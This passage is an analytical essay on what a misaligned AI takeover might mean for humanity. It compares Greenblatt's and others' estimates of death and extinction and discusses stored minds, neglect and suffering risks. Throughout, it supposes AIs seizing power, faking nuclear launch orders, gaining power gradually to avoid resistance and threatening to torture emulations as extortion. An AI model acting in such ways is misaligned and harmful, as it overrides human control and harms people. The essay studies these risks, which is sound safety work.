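He begins with industry. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, because it cares slightly or because someone would pay it. He also thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, owing to impatience, a race between AIs or neglect. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore

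0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68,

which he rounds to 70%.

Greenblatt then allows a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, to which the AI would devote more than a thousandth of its resources. A motive that strong would usually overcome impatience or a race, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the result to 72%. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly. He finally estimates a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He expects it to kill about 30% of people on average.

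Deliberate killing adds an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. If industry does not wipe people out, he expects the takeover to kill 25% of them on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. Humanity's chance of escaping extinction from all three causes is

0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.78,

so the chance of extinction is about 22%. Greenblatt rounds it to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which gives total expected deaths of

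0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

The 35% is consistent with his other figures. If the cases where everyone dies are left out, industry kills about 16% of people on average, the takeover 21% and deliberate killing 4%. Applying these losses one after another leaves about 63% of people alive. His final figure of 50% is an average over very different outcomes, not a prediction that half of humanity will die.

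### Changing one input

A commenter on Redwood Research's copy of the notes found the argument reasonable, but put the chance of the AI caring even a little at no more than 10–15%. The commenter gave 1% to preferences left over from training, 1% to compensation from humans in other branches of reality, and a combined 5–10% to the two kinds of trade with aliens. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15% lowers the 68% estimate to 12%.

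The table shows how this and other changes affect the results. The last column gives the results if industry kills everyone whenever the AI has no motive to prevent it, which Greenblatt expects by default.

| Change to Greenblatt's inputs | A small motive exists and is enough | Everyone dies, from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 22% |
| 50% chance of any motive | 40% | 54% |
| 15% chance of any motive | 12% | 86% |
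| 30% chance that the takeover itself kills everyone | 68% | 43% |

Several readers thought Greenblatt had underestimated deaths from the takeover. One pointed out that the leaders of human coups spare people because they want subjects to rule, but an AI would not need subjects. Another suggested that an AI with enough robots to rebuild could start a nuclear war by faking launch orders. Greenblatt guessed that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity. He also thought an AI might do better to gain power gradually, since mass killing could provoke a stronger response.

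### Would the reasons fail together?

Greenblatt's 85% combines several reasons for keeping humans. In the comments he later gave separate figures for the two main ones. He put the chance that the AI itself cares enough to spend one part in 10 billion of its resources on keeping humans alive at 35%, though elsewhere in the same discussion he put slight kindness at roughly 50%. He gave 75% to trade providing enough reason. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one of them holds is

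1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 84%,

which is almost the same as his original figure.

He accepted that the two reasons are not fully independent. If he came to think that humans, on reflection, would not care about rescuing other humans, he would expect less from both distant trading partners and AIs. Suppose that kindness is equally likely to be common or rare among powerful minds. If it is common, the AI has a 60% chance of caring and trade has a 95% chance of working. If it is rare, the chances are 10% and 55%. The averages are still 35% and 75%. The chance that at least one reason holds is 98% if kindness is common and about 60% if it is rare, or 79% overall. This is only five percentage points lower than if the reasons were independent, but learning that kindness is rare would lower both estimates at once.

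It would matter more if the arguments for trade all failed for the same reason. Greenblatt's 75% assumes that the AI cares about acausal trade and that nobody offers it more for a different outcome. If there is only an even chance that both conditions hold, and trade otherwise fails, the 84% falls to 59%. After the 20% allowance for motives that are not enough, the chance of survival is about 48%. An AI that ignored all speculative considerations would disregard possible simulators, distant survivors and alien buyers, leaving only the 35% chance that it cares about humans, or 28% after the same allowance.

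Treating each speculative reason in a long list as a separate chance of survival is a mistake. Five independent reasons with a 20% chance each give a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. But if all five depend on whether the AI takes such arguments seriously, and it has a 20% chance of doing so, the total is still 20%.

Other reasons for keeping humans may make up for one another's weaknesses, which would give humanity some protection from more than one kind of AI. One commenter saw about a 50% chance that AIs, after thinking about their goals, would end up maximising whatever they wanted most. Such an AI might give no resources to a weak preference for humans, but it would still have a reason to keep them in exchange for more of whatever it was maximising. A less single-minded AI might dismiss arguments about simulations but leave people alone on moral grounds.

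Impatience, races and neglect could override any weak motive to keep humans. The probability in the first step of Greenblatt's calculation therefore cannot exceed 80%, however many weak reasons the AI has. Only a strong motive, or an AI that did not want to expand quickly, could raise it further.

### Other people's figures

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%. His list of guesses gives a similar result, with a 22% chance of takeover and an 11% chance that most humans die because of one. In a 2023 reply to the same post, Greenblatt estimated a 50% chance that the AI would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone. He later edited the 50% down to 20%.

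In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, Levin admires Greenblatt's work but expects the outcome to be closer to all or nothing. He doubts that people would let an AI boil the oceans without resisting, and thinks they would either defeat it early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also expects some AIs to be too irrational to weigh galaxies against human lives.

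Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence leaves humanity extinct or reduced to a tiny population in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. From these he calculates expected deaths of about 89% if there is a takeover. The calculation works if all takeovers fall into the first two groups and the middle group loses half its people on average:

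(29 + 4) ÷ 37 ≈ 89%.

But that excludes takeovers in which almost no one dies. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, expected deaths would fall to about 70%.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic, but do not give a number. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They do not claim complete certainty, and compare their book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. They mainly disagree with Greenblatt about whether the AI would have any motive to keep humans alive. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, they write that it probably won't care even a little. Greenblatt's first step would give a survival chance below 5% only if the chance of any motive were below about 6%.

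*Quick polls on AGI doom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, asked readers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. Twelve readers estimated the chance that AGI would cause mass loss of life, and their median answer was 15%. The median was also 15% for humanity losing control without mass deaths, but only five to seven people answered that question. These figures are much lower than the other estimates partly because they do not assume a takeover.

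| Source | What the figure measures | What it assumes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Chance that everyone dies | Takeover | 25% |
| Greenblatt | Average share of people who die | Takeover | 50% |
| Christiano | Chance that billions die | Takeover | About 50% |
| Levin | Average share of people who die | Takeover | 89% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Chance that everyone dies | A rush to build AI smarter than humans | Overwhelmingly likely |
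| *Quick polls on AGI doom* | Chance of mass loss of life | AGI, with or without a takeover | 15% (median) |

### Why these are not chances that minds would be kept

All of these figures are about living people. Greenblatt counts uploads that people would not accept as deaths, and he told a commenter that he would also count an upload that the AI paused and never restarted. Levin's 29% covers both extinction and the survival of a small captive population. In the forum poll, readers judged only whether it would be doom if an AI froze people and later revived them, or kept about a thousand people in a space station. None of these sources estimates how likely an AI would be to store records or run simulations.

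The distinction between keeping people alive and storing their minds matters most when the AI's motive is trade. Greenblatt guessed that 60% of his case depended on trade and 40% on the AI's own kindness. Applied to his 70% chance that people stay alive, this split gives 42 percentage points for trade and 28 for kindness. One commenter thought an AI hoping to trade would store people digitally, since it could still rebuild the solar system later for a trading partner who wanted living humans. If every AI motivated by trade did this, the chance that people stayed alive would fall from 70% to 28%, but the chance that the AI kept human minds in some form would still be 70%.

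Greenblatt expects anyone who gives up resources to keep humans alive to care about what people want, and many people would regard being scanned and uploaded without their consent as death. He also thinks that putting people in shelters would delay the AI about as much as scanning them. He therefore doubts that his estimates depend much on whether such uploads count as deaths.

None of these people has estimated the chance, *r*, that an AI would store at least some human minds if nobody survived. With Greenblatt's 25% for extinction, the chance that some human minds remain, living or stored, is 75% + 25% × *r*. With the 86% that follows from the commenter's more pessimistic view, it is 14% + 86% × *r*. If *r* rises from 10% to 50%, Greenblatt's total rises from about 78% to 88%, while the pessimistic total rises from about 23% to 57%. So the more likely someone thinks extinction is, the more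 their answer depends on *r*.

The estimates for living people are a poor guide to *r*. Greenblatt's 85% covers caring and trade but not the value of brains as information, which could lead an AI to store people it didn't want to keep alive. But in many of the worlds where everyone dies, the AI expects nothing in return for keeping people, so it would have one less reason to store anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares can, without contradiction, expect AI to kill everyone and regard the sale of stored minds as the most plausible way for humans to continue.

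Simulated humans would need a separate estimate. The commenter who gave 1% to leftover preferences thought that if an AI that took over did keep some human-related goals, then 99% of the time it would simulate crude versions of humans who praised its work around the clock. The commenter admitted making up the 99%. In such a world, everyone counted in a survival estimate could be dead while the AI ran enormous numbers of human-like minds.

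## What neglect would mean for stored and running minds

Anyone the AI keeps alive counts as a survivor in these estimates, even someone kept in a bare room for a thousand years. *Neglect* means keeping minds without attending to their welfare or using them in ways that require their distress. A neglectful AI would not use resources to improve their lives, as a caring one would, or run painful experiments on them. If they suffer, it is because nobody provides what they need or repairs what breaks.

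### Why an indifferent AI would mostly store minds

An AI that stores minds because it may need them later has no reason to run them in the meantime. The records need only safe storage. They have no experiences, so a stored person cannot be bored, lonely or afraid, however long the AI ignores them. If the AI ran the record after a billion years, the person would probably remember the time before the scan and nothing since.

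Records would satisfy some of the reasons for keeping humans but not others.

| Why the AI keeps humans | Would records be enough? |
|---|---|
| Information in their brains | Yes, once the AI has checked that its scans are complete |
| Predicting other minds | Between predictions, yes |
| Selling minds to aliens | Yes, until a buyer runs them |
| Impressing aliens who might inspect | Probably not |
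| Payment from distant civilisations | Only if the payers accept records |
| A slight wish for humans to exist | Perhaps, if the AI thinks a stored human exists |
| A slight wish for humans to do well | No |
| Respect for beings already present | No, unless people agree to storage |

The first three reasons don't require the AI to care about people or to expect anyone to check on them. An AI with only these reasons would probably leave most of its preserved minds in storage. Those minds would not suffer, but they would lose the lives they might have had, and a record that nobody ever runs is hard to tell apart from a death. One commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* would not feel saved even if someone ran his record, because he thought a copy with his memories would be more like a twin.

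An AI could also destroy records by neglecting them. Another commenter estimated that the containers used in cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, lose about 1% of their liquid nitrogen a day. If nobody refilled a full container, it would run dry in just over three months. An AI that kept the brains only because it had not yet discarded them might therefore lose them all, while one that wanted them to last for millions of years would choose a method that needed less upkeep, such as chemical preservation or several digital copies.

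Restarting humanity later from stored DNA and historical records, as Turchin imagined, would take even fewer resources, but everyone now alive would die. According to the same discussion, AIs posing as humans could form the first society.

### Running minds that nobody looks after

Because running minds use resources, an indifferent AI would normally switch off any it had no use for. It would deliberately leave them running only if something required them to run but not to be well. For example, a distant civilisation might bargain for their survival but forget to specify living conditions, or the AI might have a weak preference for humans to exist. The AI might also overlook a few emulations that used too little power to notice.

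Living people in a shelter would at least have one another. They could make music, argue about politics and teach their children, so their lives need not be monotonous. But they could not leave, and they might be unable to repair the machines that supplied their air. A neglectful keeper also would not enlarge the shelter as its population grew. At 1% growth a year, a shelter built for 10,000 people would have to hold about ten million after 700 years, so the inhabitants would have to limit births or go hungry.

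An emulation might be alone. An AI that needed only one running mind would have no reason to run a second, and the simplest environment for that mind might be a single unchanging room. If the AI ran many emulations together, they could talk, but nobody would protect them from one another. In a world like the one Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, the first person to master the simulation would become dictator over everyone else because the AI would not intervene.

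Some emulations might also have faults, since nobody yet knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. If a scan missed something that regulates mood or pain, the emulation might remember its life correctly but feel constantly ill. An AI that tested only what it needed, such as memory, would have no reason to look for or correct this fault. If it scanned everyone by the same method, every emulation might have the fault. Even with company and a varied world, these emulations might be unable to enjoy either.

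People in a shelter would eventually die, unless the AI had promised to maintain their numbers and kept reviving them. An emulation could end its life only if it could stop its own program from inside its simulated world, and even then the AI might restart it from a stored copy. If it ran a thousand times faster than a biological brain, it would live through a thousand years for each year of neglect. People may disagree about whether an endless, empty life is better than none, but an emulation that could not end its life for good would have to keep living even if it preferred death.

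### Evidence from solitary confinement

Prisoners in solitary confinement usually spend 22 to 24 hours a day in a cell, with almost no company or activities. Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020), in *Shedding Light on “the Hole”*, reviewed 13 studies that compared such prisoners with others in ordinary prison conditions. They pooled five of these studies, covering 4,517 people, and found that isolated prisoners' psychological symptoms were 0.45 standard deviations worse. If symptoms follow a bell curve, the average isolated prisoner has worse symptoms than about two thirds of prisoners in ordinary conditions. The differences were similar for mood, psychotic symptoms and hostility.

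One large study in the review found that prisoners who had been in solitary confinement were 1.78 times as likely as others to die by suicide within a year of release. But when Luigi and colleagues combined two studies of deaths from all causes, the increase was not statistically significant.

*The cruel and unusual phenomenology of solitary confinement* describes how some isolated prisoners become severely bored, lose their sense of time or see things that are not there. Some can no longer tell whether they are being hurt or are hurting themselves. An emulation with no body and little to perceive would have even less to keep its mind steady, unless the AI had altered it to need less.

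Some of the harm may come from being punished or mistreated rather than from being alone. Luigi and colleagues note that hostile staff may trouble prisoners as much as isolation does. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on people isolated as a punishment. In Louisiana, these prisoners had about twice the odds of self-harm as those isolated for administrative reasons or their own protection. A neglectful AI would not be punishing anyone, so this part of the harm might not apply to the minds it neglects.

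But isolation can also harm people when it is not officially meant as punishment. *Long-term segregation in mental health hospitals* (2026) draws on accounts from patients in England, their families and staff, who described mental and physical deterioration and a loss of hope. These patients also lived in institutions with a culture of fear and containment, so their experience does not show what isolation would do by itself.

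Prisons also tend to isolate people who were already unwell. Giguère and colleagues found that the odds of being sent to disciplinary confinement were 1.23 times as high for prisoners with a mental disorder. This selection is unlikely to explain all the harm, because the effect in the earlier review by Luigi's team rose slightly, to 0.51, when they left out a study of only mentally ill prisoners.

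The greatest difficulty is duration. Many studies do not record how long people spent alone. Two studies interviewed prisoners repeatedly, for up to two or three months. In one, isolated prisoners stayed depressed and anxious while the others improved. In the other, both groups improved. A much larger Danish study found that people isolated as a punishment were more likely than other prisoners to receive mental health care within three years. The Louisiana study found that each 90-day stay raised the odds of later self-harm by about 3%. If that effect compounded, the odds would more than triple over ten years, but an emulation might run for thousands of years. It might adapt or deteriorate in ways that no prisoner has lived long enough to experience.

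Prison studies may also understate the harm, because prisons move some of the worst-affected people to psychiatric units, which a neglectful AI would not have. In a small study with no comparison group, 40% of 55 prisoners with no earlier mental disorder went from disciplinary confinement to a psychiatric unit after their condition worsened or they threatened or attempted suicide.

### Evidence from captive animals

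People living together in a shelter may be more like zoo animals than like isolated prisoners, since zookeepers often protect their animals well but give them little choice. Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016) found that 84% of the mammal species they studied generally lived longer in zoos than in the wild (*Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*).

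A long life can still be a bad one. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions* reports that polar bears have consistently survived better in zoos than in the wild. But captive polar bears that pace along fixed routes spend about half of their observed time doing so, according to *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles* (Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues, 2023). Pacing is usually a sign of poor welfare, though *Zoo Animal Welfare Assessment* cautions that some repetitive behaviour may help an animal cope.

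Bandeli and colleagues wanted to know why some carnivores struggle in captivity while others do well. They divided the distance each species travels in a day by the distance around its yearly range. A low ratio means the animals use a small part of their range at a time and keep moving to new places. This ratio explained 63% of the variation between species in how much time they spent pacing, or 44% with polar bears left out. Species with low ratios also lost more of their young in captivity. The distance they travelled each day did not predict either problem.

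The team concluded that a larger enclosure would not be enough. They suggested giving animals more control over their surroundings, more novelty or harder problems to solve, but had not tested which helps most. If humans are similar, an AI that gave people a huge territory but no say in how they lived might leave them worse off than one that gave them a small territory and let them run it.

In *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, Meagher and Mason (2012) found that even American mink suffer from monotony, though they seem better suited to cages because they breed successfully on fur farms. The researchers kept 16 mink in bare cages and gave another 13 access to running water and toys, with new objects every month. After about seven months, they showed the animals ten things, including some that mink dislike, such as puffs of air. The mink from bare cages approached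 them sooner and also ate more treats. Apathetic or depressed animals would have shown less interest, so the researchers concluded that these mink were bored.

A farmer who counted only surviving mink would not notice if they were bored. An AI that had agreed to keep a certain number of humans alive could also overlook their boredom, or know about it and have no reason to relieve it.

The comparison has limits. People can invent games and tell stories in a bare room, which mink cannot do. They can also understand that nobody will ever let them out, which might make captivity much worse. Zoo animals have keepers who feed them and treat their illnesses, while people under a neglectful AI would have to do this for themselves with whatever equipment they had.

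### Would a good life take much more?

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people who survived under AI rule would probably live well. Farmers make animals suffer because the cheapest ways of producing meat and eggs hurt them. A mature superintelligence would need nothing that humans produce, so it would have no such reason to hurt people. It would also have all the technology needed to give them good lives. Once it had decided to give humanity some matter and computing power, it could use those resources as well as possible, even leaving people some problems to solve for themselves.

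On this view, people would mainly lack power and room to grow. The AI might deny them direct access to the physical world so that they could not threaten it. Because they would have so little matter, none of them could ever become as capable as the AIs in charge, and their civilisation might end sooner than it otherwise would.

The resource figures support the claim that an AI would need little to keep people comfortable. If it had already delayed its expansion by a month because it wanted people to do well, it would be unlikely to refuse them better housing, which would take far fewer resources than the delay.

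But that depends on why it kept them. Let *e* be what the AI gives up to make their lives good, *g* what its other goals gain from this, and *u* the value it places on their welfare for its own sake. The AI provides good lives if

*g* + *u* > *e*.

The optimistic argument shows that *e* is close to zero. For an indifferent AI, *u* is exactly zero, so only *g* could outweigh *e*. If nobody rewards the AI for treating people well, *g* is also zero, and even a tiny *e* outweighs it. The AI would then give people only what they needed to stay in existence.

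An indifferent AI might still give people good lives if someone rewarded it for doing so. Under Matolcsi's proposal, the AI would earn its reward only if it let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If the reward required only that humans stay alive, the AI would have no incentive to spend resources on their welfare beyond what survival required.

The AI might also alter people's brains to make them accept confinement, since contented, passive people might need fewer guards. If it needed only calm behaviour, it would have no reason to prefer people who felt calm to people who had merely lost the ability to complain. Most people today would refuse to be changed so that they enjoyed an empty room, but people changed in that way would not suffer there. People who could only smile might suffer without anyone knowing, and distant observers would find it hard to tell which change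 had been made.

### What slight caring would change

If the AI cares even slightly about human welfare, *u* is above zero, and a small *u* may be enough because *e* is so small. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* assumes this slight concern. In the comments, its author put the chance of extinction at 20% and the chance that humanity gets a significant share of the reachable universe at 2%. The author gave only about 1% to futures seriously distorted from what people would want, given their resources. That leaves about 77% for futures in which people live well but have little power.

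One commenter called this outcome a very fragile balance, because an AI that valued humans slightly less would let them die and one that valued them slightly more would share power with them. The balance seems less fragile when measured in resources. An AI that spent anywhere from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of its resources on people could keep them comfortable while giving them little of the universe.

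Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger objection in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI partly instilled with human values might care about only some of the things people want, or about a distorted version of them, rather than giving all human values a low weight. They imagine one that builds people a small, habitable world and grants all their apparent wishes, including wishes for revenge that those people might have outgrown. They consider even a terrarium of happy humans an unlikely outcome.

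An AI that cares slightly about humans may not care about their welfare. If it only wants humans to exist, *u* is still zero, and it could neglect them as thoroughly as an indifferent AI would. Even if looking after people takes few resources, an AI that wants them to be happy by its own standards might alter them all instead, because that might take just as few.

An AI that respected people's boundaries would not alter them, but it might not help them either. It could refuse to interfere when the air supply in their shelter failed or when one of them seized power, and they might find its respect hard to distinguish from neglect. The optimistic argument is strongest for an AI that wants people to have what they want, since it would have a reason to repair the air supply and to ask before changing anything else.

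## When keeping human minds would cause suffering

A neglected mind suffers because nobody provides what it needs. A mind that the AI uses for something could suffer because of the use itself, even if the AI maintained it perfectly. For this to happen, four conditions have to hold together:

1. The AI runs the mind.
2. The running mind is sentient, which means that it can feel.
3. The mind's distress helps the AI's purpose or makes no difference to it.
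4. No preference of the AI's own, and no bargain with anyone else, prevents the suffering.

An AI that only stores minds doesn't meet the first condition. The second depends on whether computation can produce experience and how much of a person the AI simulates. The last two depend on why the AI is running minds.

### Incidental and deliberate suffering

A small group of researchers studies *s-risks* (suffering risks). *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines them as risks of severe suffering far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far.

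*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) classifies s-risks mainly by whether anyone wants the suffering. Suffering is *incidental* if it is a by-product of an efficient way to achieve something else. The agent responsible may not care about the suffering, or may dislike it but be unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to avoid it. Suffering is *agential* if an agent sets out to cause harm, whether from sadism, hatred or revenge, or to force an opponent to yield. Baumann adds a third kind, natural suffering, such as that of wild animals.

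An indifferent AI has almost no motive for deliberate cruelty, because torturing people takes computing power and the AI places no value on their suffering. For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) treats indifference in a misaligned AI as preferable to malice. Threats are the exception, because an indifferent AI can still harm people to get something from somebody else.

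An AI's indifference would not protect human minds from incidental suffering. If a painful experiment and a painless one gave the same results, an indifferent AI would run whichever took less computing, even if the difference were only a thousandth of one per cent. Whether the subjects suffered would therefore depend on facts about engineering that nobody yet knows.

Baumann points out that the evolution of pain suggests minds may learn more efficiently from both negative and positive signals than from positive signals alone. Sotala and Gloor worry for the same reason that an AI might build worker programs that feel pain. Human minds can already feel pain, and removing that capacity would take the AI extra work and might change the behaviour it wanted to observe.

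### Farms and laboratories

Factory farming is the usual example of incidental suffering. DiGiovanni reports in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and that the number had reached about 70 billion by 2020. That is about nine for every person then alive. Hardly anyone involved wants the animals to suffer, but they do as a by-product of producing cheap meat and eggs.

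The four conditions hold on many farms. The animals are alive and can probably feel, and their distress does little to reduce output. Some people object, but too few to end the practice. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes factory farming as similar in structure to an incidental s-risk, though smaller. Baumann does not count it as one, because an s-risk must exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude.

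Animal experiments are a closer match for an AI that wants information. In many experiments, the animal's pain serves no purpose and researchers can relieve it, but in others they are measuring its distress. The researchers who tested caged mink for boredom, for example, could not have given toys to the mink in bare cages without losing the comparison they needed. People usually limit such experiments because they care about the animals. Sotala and Gloor cite a US National Research Council committee on pain in laboratory animals, which argued that scientists should regard at least all vertebrates as able to feel pain. An indifferent AI might know that the minds it studies can suffer and have no reason to act on that knowledge.

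The comparison fails in one important respect, because a farmer needs hens to get eggs, but an AI that wants to know how people behave might get its answer from a model that feels nothing. Such a model would probably also take less computing, since it could leave out most of what happens in a brain. The pressure for efficiency that makes hens miserable could therefore lead an AI away from sentient minds. In a 2017 argument that Sotala and Gloor discuss, West makes a similar point about people, who he thinks are generally "not evil, just lazy". If growing meat from cells became cheaper than farming, the wish for cheap meat would help to end factory farms. West accepts that efficiency might also lead to new suffering, for instance in games full of sentient characters.

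In other ways, an AI could do more harm than a farmer. Each hen needs space and feed, which limits how many a farmer can keep. An AI could copy one mind a million times and run every copy much faster than a brain.

### Why the AI might run minds, and what distress would do

The answer differs from one use to the next.

| Use | When the minds would run | What their distress would do | What might prevent it |
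|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | While the AI has questions about people | Sometimes provide the answer, otherwise make little difference | Models that don't feel |
| Replayed histories | While more runs would improve its estimates | Help the history unfold realistically | Simple models of most people |
| Display | While somebody might inspect them | Spoil the display if it showed | Inspectors who could detect hidden distress |
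| Sale | After the sale | Depends on the buyer | The buyer's values |
| A distorted preference | Perhaps for as long as the AI lasts | Nothing the AI minds, or something it wants | A preference against suffering itself |
| Threats | If the target refuses to yield | Hurt somebody who cares about the victims | Targets that never give in |

Experiments most clearly require distress when they test how minds behave under pressure. An AI preparing for conflict with other civilisations might study how a species fights when it is losing, or what its leaders do when someone threatens their children. An experiment on how people learn languages would not require distress, but an indifferent AI might still run it on subjects who were lonely or afraid.

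An AI could cause suffering just by replaying history accurately. Hunger and fear influence how people vote and when they go to war, so a realistic history would have to include them in some form. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that 795 million people were going hungry in 2017. If an AI ran the 9,600 independent histories from the earlier estimate and fully simulated that many hungry people in each, about 7.6 trillion simulated people would go hungry. A simple model could avoid this by recording a person's hunger without creating a mind that felt it.

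Sotala and Gloor also suggest that an AI might replay the whole evolution of life on Earth. It might do this to locate the *Great Filter*, Robin Hanson's term for whatever makes it so rare for lifeless matter to become a civilisation that spreads through space. Drawing on Brian Tomasik's work on wild animals, they warn that the replays could repeat the suffering of every species.

If an indifferent AI keeps people to show to observers, their distress matters to it only if an observer would notice. The AI might keep observers from noticing distress by giving people good conditions, but it might also do so by altering them until they could no longer complain.

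If the AI sells the records, the third and fourth conditions depend on a buyer whose wishes the AI may neither know nor care about. Because buyers can copy the records, the average buyer's character is a poor guide to how most copies would be treated. If 999 buyers each ran one happy copy of everyone and one other buyer ran 10,000 miserable copies of everyone, about ten out of every eleven running copies would be miserable. That buyer might not be a sadist. Sotala and Gloor note that a player of today's computer games may kill thousands of simulated opponents, and a buyer might find stored humans convenient as ready-made characters. But a buyer who could make its own sentient characters might have done so anyway, in which case the sale would have more effect on who suffered than on how many did.

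### Preferences that go wrong

An AI with a leftover preference about humans is no longer strictly indifferent, and that preference could lead to more suffering. Sotala and Gloor discuss what Bostrom calls *flawed realization*, in which an AI's goals closely resemble human values but contain a serious mistake. As a historical example of accepted values causing pain, they note that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from such people could accept a great deal of pain for the sake of propriety. Sotala and Gloor argue that a future only slightly different from a utopia could contain much more suffering than one ruled by an AI with completely alien goals.

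The worst mistake would be to reverse the AI's goal. If an AI had a detailed description of everything people value, a single sign error would make it pursue everything they dread. Sotala and Gloor describe a proposal by Yudkowsky to reduce this danger by never giving the AI a complete description of those values. Such a small error could not make an AI pursue outcomes people would find worse than death if it had no detailed idea of what those outcomes were.

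In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would acquire a faint liking for every idea it met in training. If it did, they write, it would care about Hell about as much as Heaven unless it had some bias towards ideas that people speak well of. Sotala and Gloor think that if an AI gave every living person a planet or galaxy to rule without restrictions, some would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty. The victims could be new minds that had never agreed to live there.

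The newest work on deliberate suffering is about how an AI might come to want to cause it. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* described the Center on Long-Term Risk's main concern as suffering that AIs create during conflicts with one another. The Center's 2026 agenda also covers spite, sadism and a liking for punishment outside any conflict. Its researchers study *personas*, bundles of traits that tend to occur together in the text a model learns from. Training that strengthens one trait may bring out the others.

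Training a model to have one trait can unexpectedly give it others. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises an experiment in which Anders Cairns Woodruff trained the language model GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture. None of the training examples showed harmful behaviour, but the model then gave misaligned answers to an average of 15.9% of the test questions. This is evidence that a nasty manner can appear without anyone intending it, but much weaker evidence that a future AI would have a lasting wish to make people suffer. Most of the reasons an AI might keep humans don't depend on such a wish.

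Greenblatt considers a similar case in his notes for Redwood Research. He thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on goals less specific than one about the condition of the people now alive. If a preference about the condition of those people did survive, he expects the result to be somewhat bad, but probably much less bad than a universe designed to contain as much suffering as possible.

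### Threats

Greenblatt also doubts that anyone would have much reason to harm a powerless group of humans. He says threats could lead to such harm, and thinks the outcomes would probably be worse than death. The AI might make the threat itself, or another system might pay it to carry the threat out.

Many people believe some conditions are worse than death. Sotala and Gloor cite a study of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most of whom said this of being incontinent, unable to get out of bed or dependent on a feeding tube. The patients were judging conditions they might not have experienced, and people often adapt better than they expect. But someone trying to make a threat as frightening as possible would choose something much worse, and could restart a victim who died.

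Captive humans would have nothing to offer, so the target would have to be a powerful third party who cared about them. Suppose, for illustration, that a compassionate civilisation would give up ten galaxies to prevent an AI from torturing a billion emulations, and that the torture would use a thousandth of a galaxy. If the civilisation yields, the AI gains ten galaxies. If it refuses, the AI loses a thousandth of one. With *p* as the chance that it yields, the threat is worth making if

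10*p* > 0.001(1 − *p*),

which requires *p* to be only about one in 10,000. If the civilisation is certain to refuse, the AI loses by making the threat.

Compassionate aliens might trade for human minds, but the same compassion would let an AI hurt them by mistreating those minds. Sotala and Gloor give a similar warning about AI design. If developers built an AI to fall back on reducing suffering when its other goals failed, rival AIs could create suffering to control it.

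Several considerations suggest that such threats would be rare. A sensible target might refuse to give in to any of them, to avoid attracting more. An AI that could sell its records to a kind buyer might prefer that to conflict with an equally strong civilisation. And the records would give the AI extra leverage only over a target that cared about these particular people, because if the target cared about suffering in general, the AI could threaten to create new minds and make them suffer instead.

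Threats can go wrong even between capable agents. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni imagines two AIs dividing a resource. Each builds a successor that will always demand 60% of it, before it can check what the other has done. The demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down. If each has also bound itself to punish a refusal, it may carry out the punishment even though doing so no longer benefits anyone.

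One proposed remedy is a *surrogate goal*. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016 and Baumann named it in 2017. Before any dispute begins, the likely target gives its successor a new aversion that is slightly stronger than its aversion to the real harm. For example, the successor might hate grey cubes of a certain size slightly more than it hates torture. An extortionist would then do better to threaten it with cubes, and if the threat failed, nobody would suffer.

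The target must otherwise bargain exactly as before. If it became bolder because it had less to lose, opponents might refuse the arrangement. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to adopt arrangements like this in most cases, but thinks early AIs or their makers could rule them out by committing too hastily. He also describes rivals who agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one, which would prevent suffering only if the simulated soldiers could not feel.

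A bargain can also forbid cruelty directly. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi would bar the AI from torturing sentient beings on the ten planets it receives as a reward. His terms would protect the people the AI found on Earth but leave a real AI free to run sentient simulations in the rest of its universe.

### Reasons to expect little suffering

The best reason for optimism is that models without feelings may be good enough for the AI's purposes. In the interview experiments, a language model could already predict many of a person's survey answers without a brain scan. An AI that could make much better predictions this way would have little use for running whole human minds.

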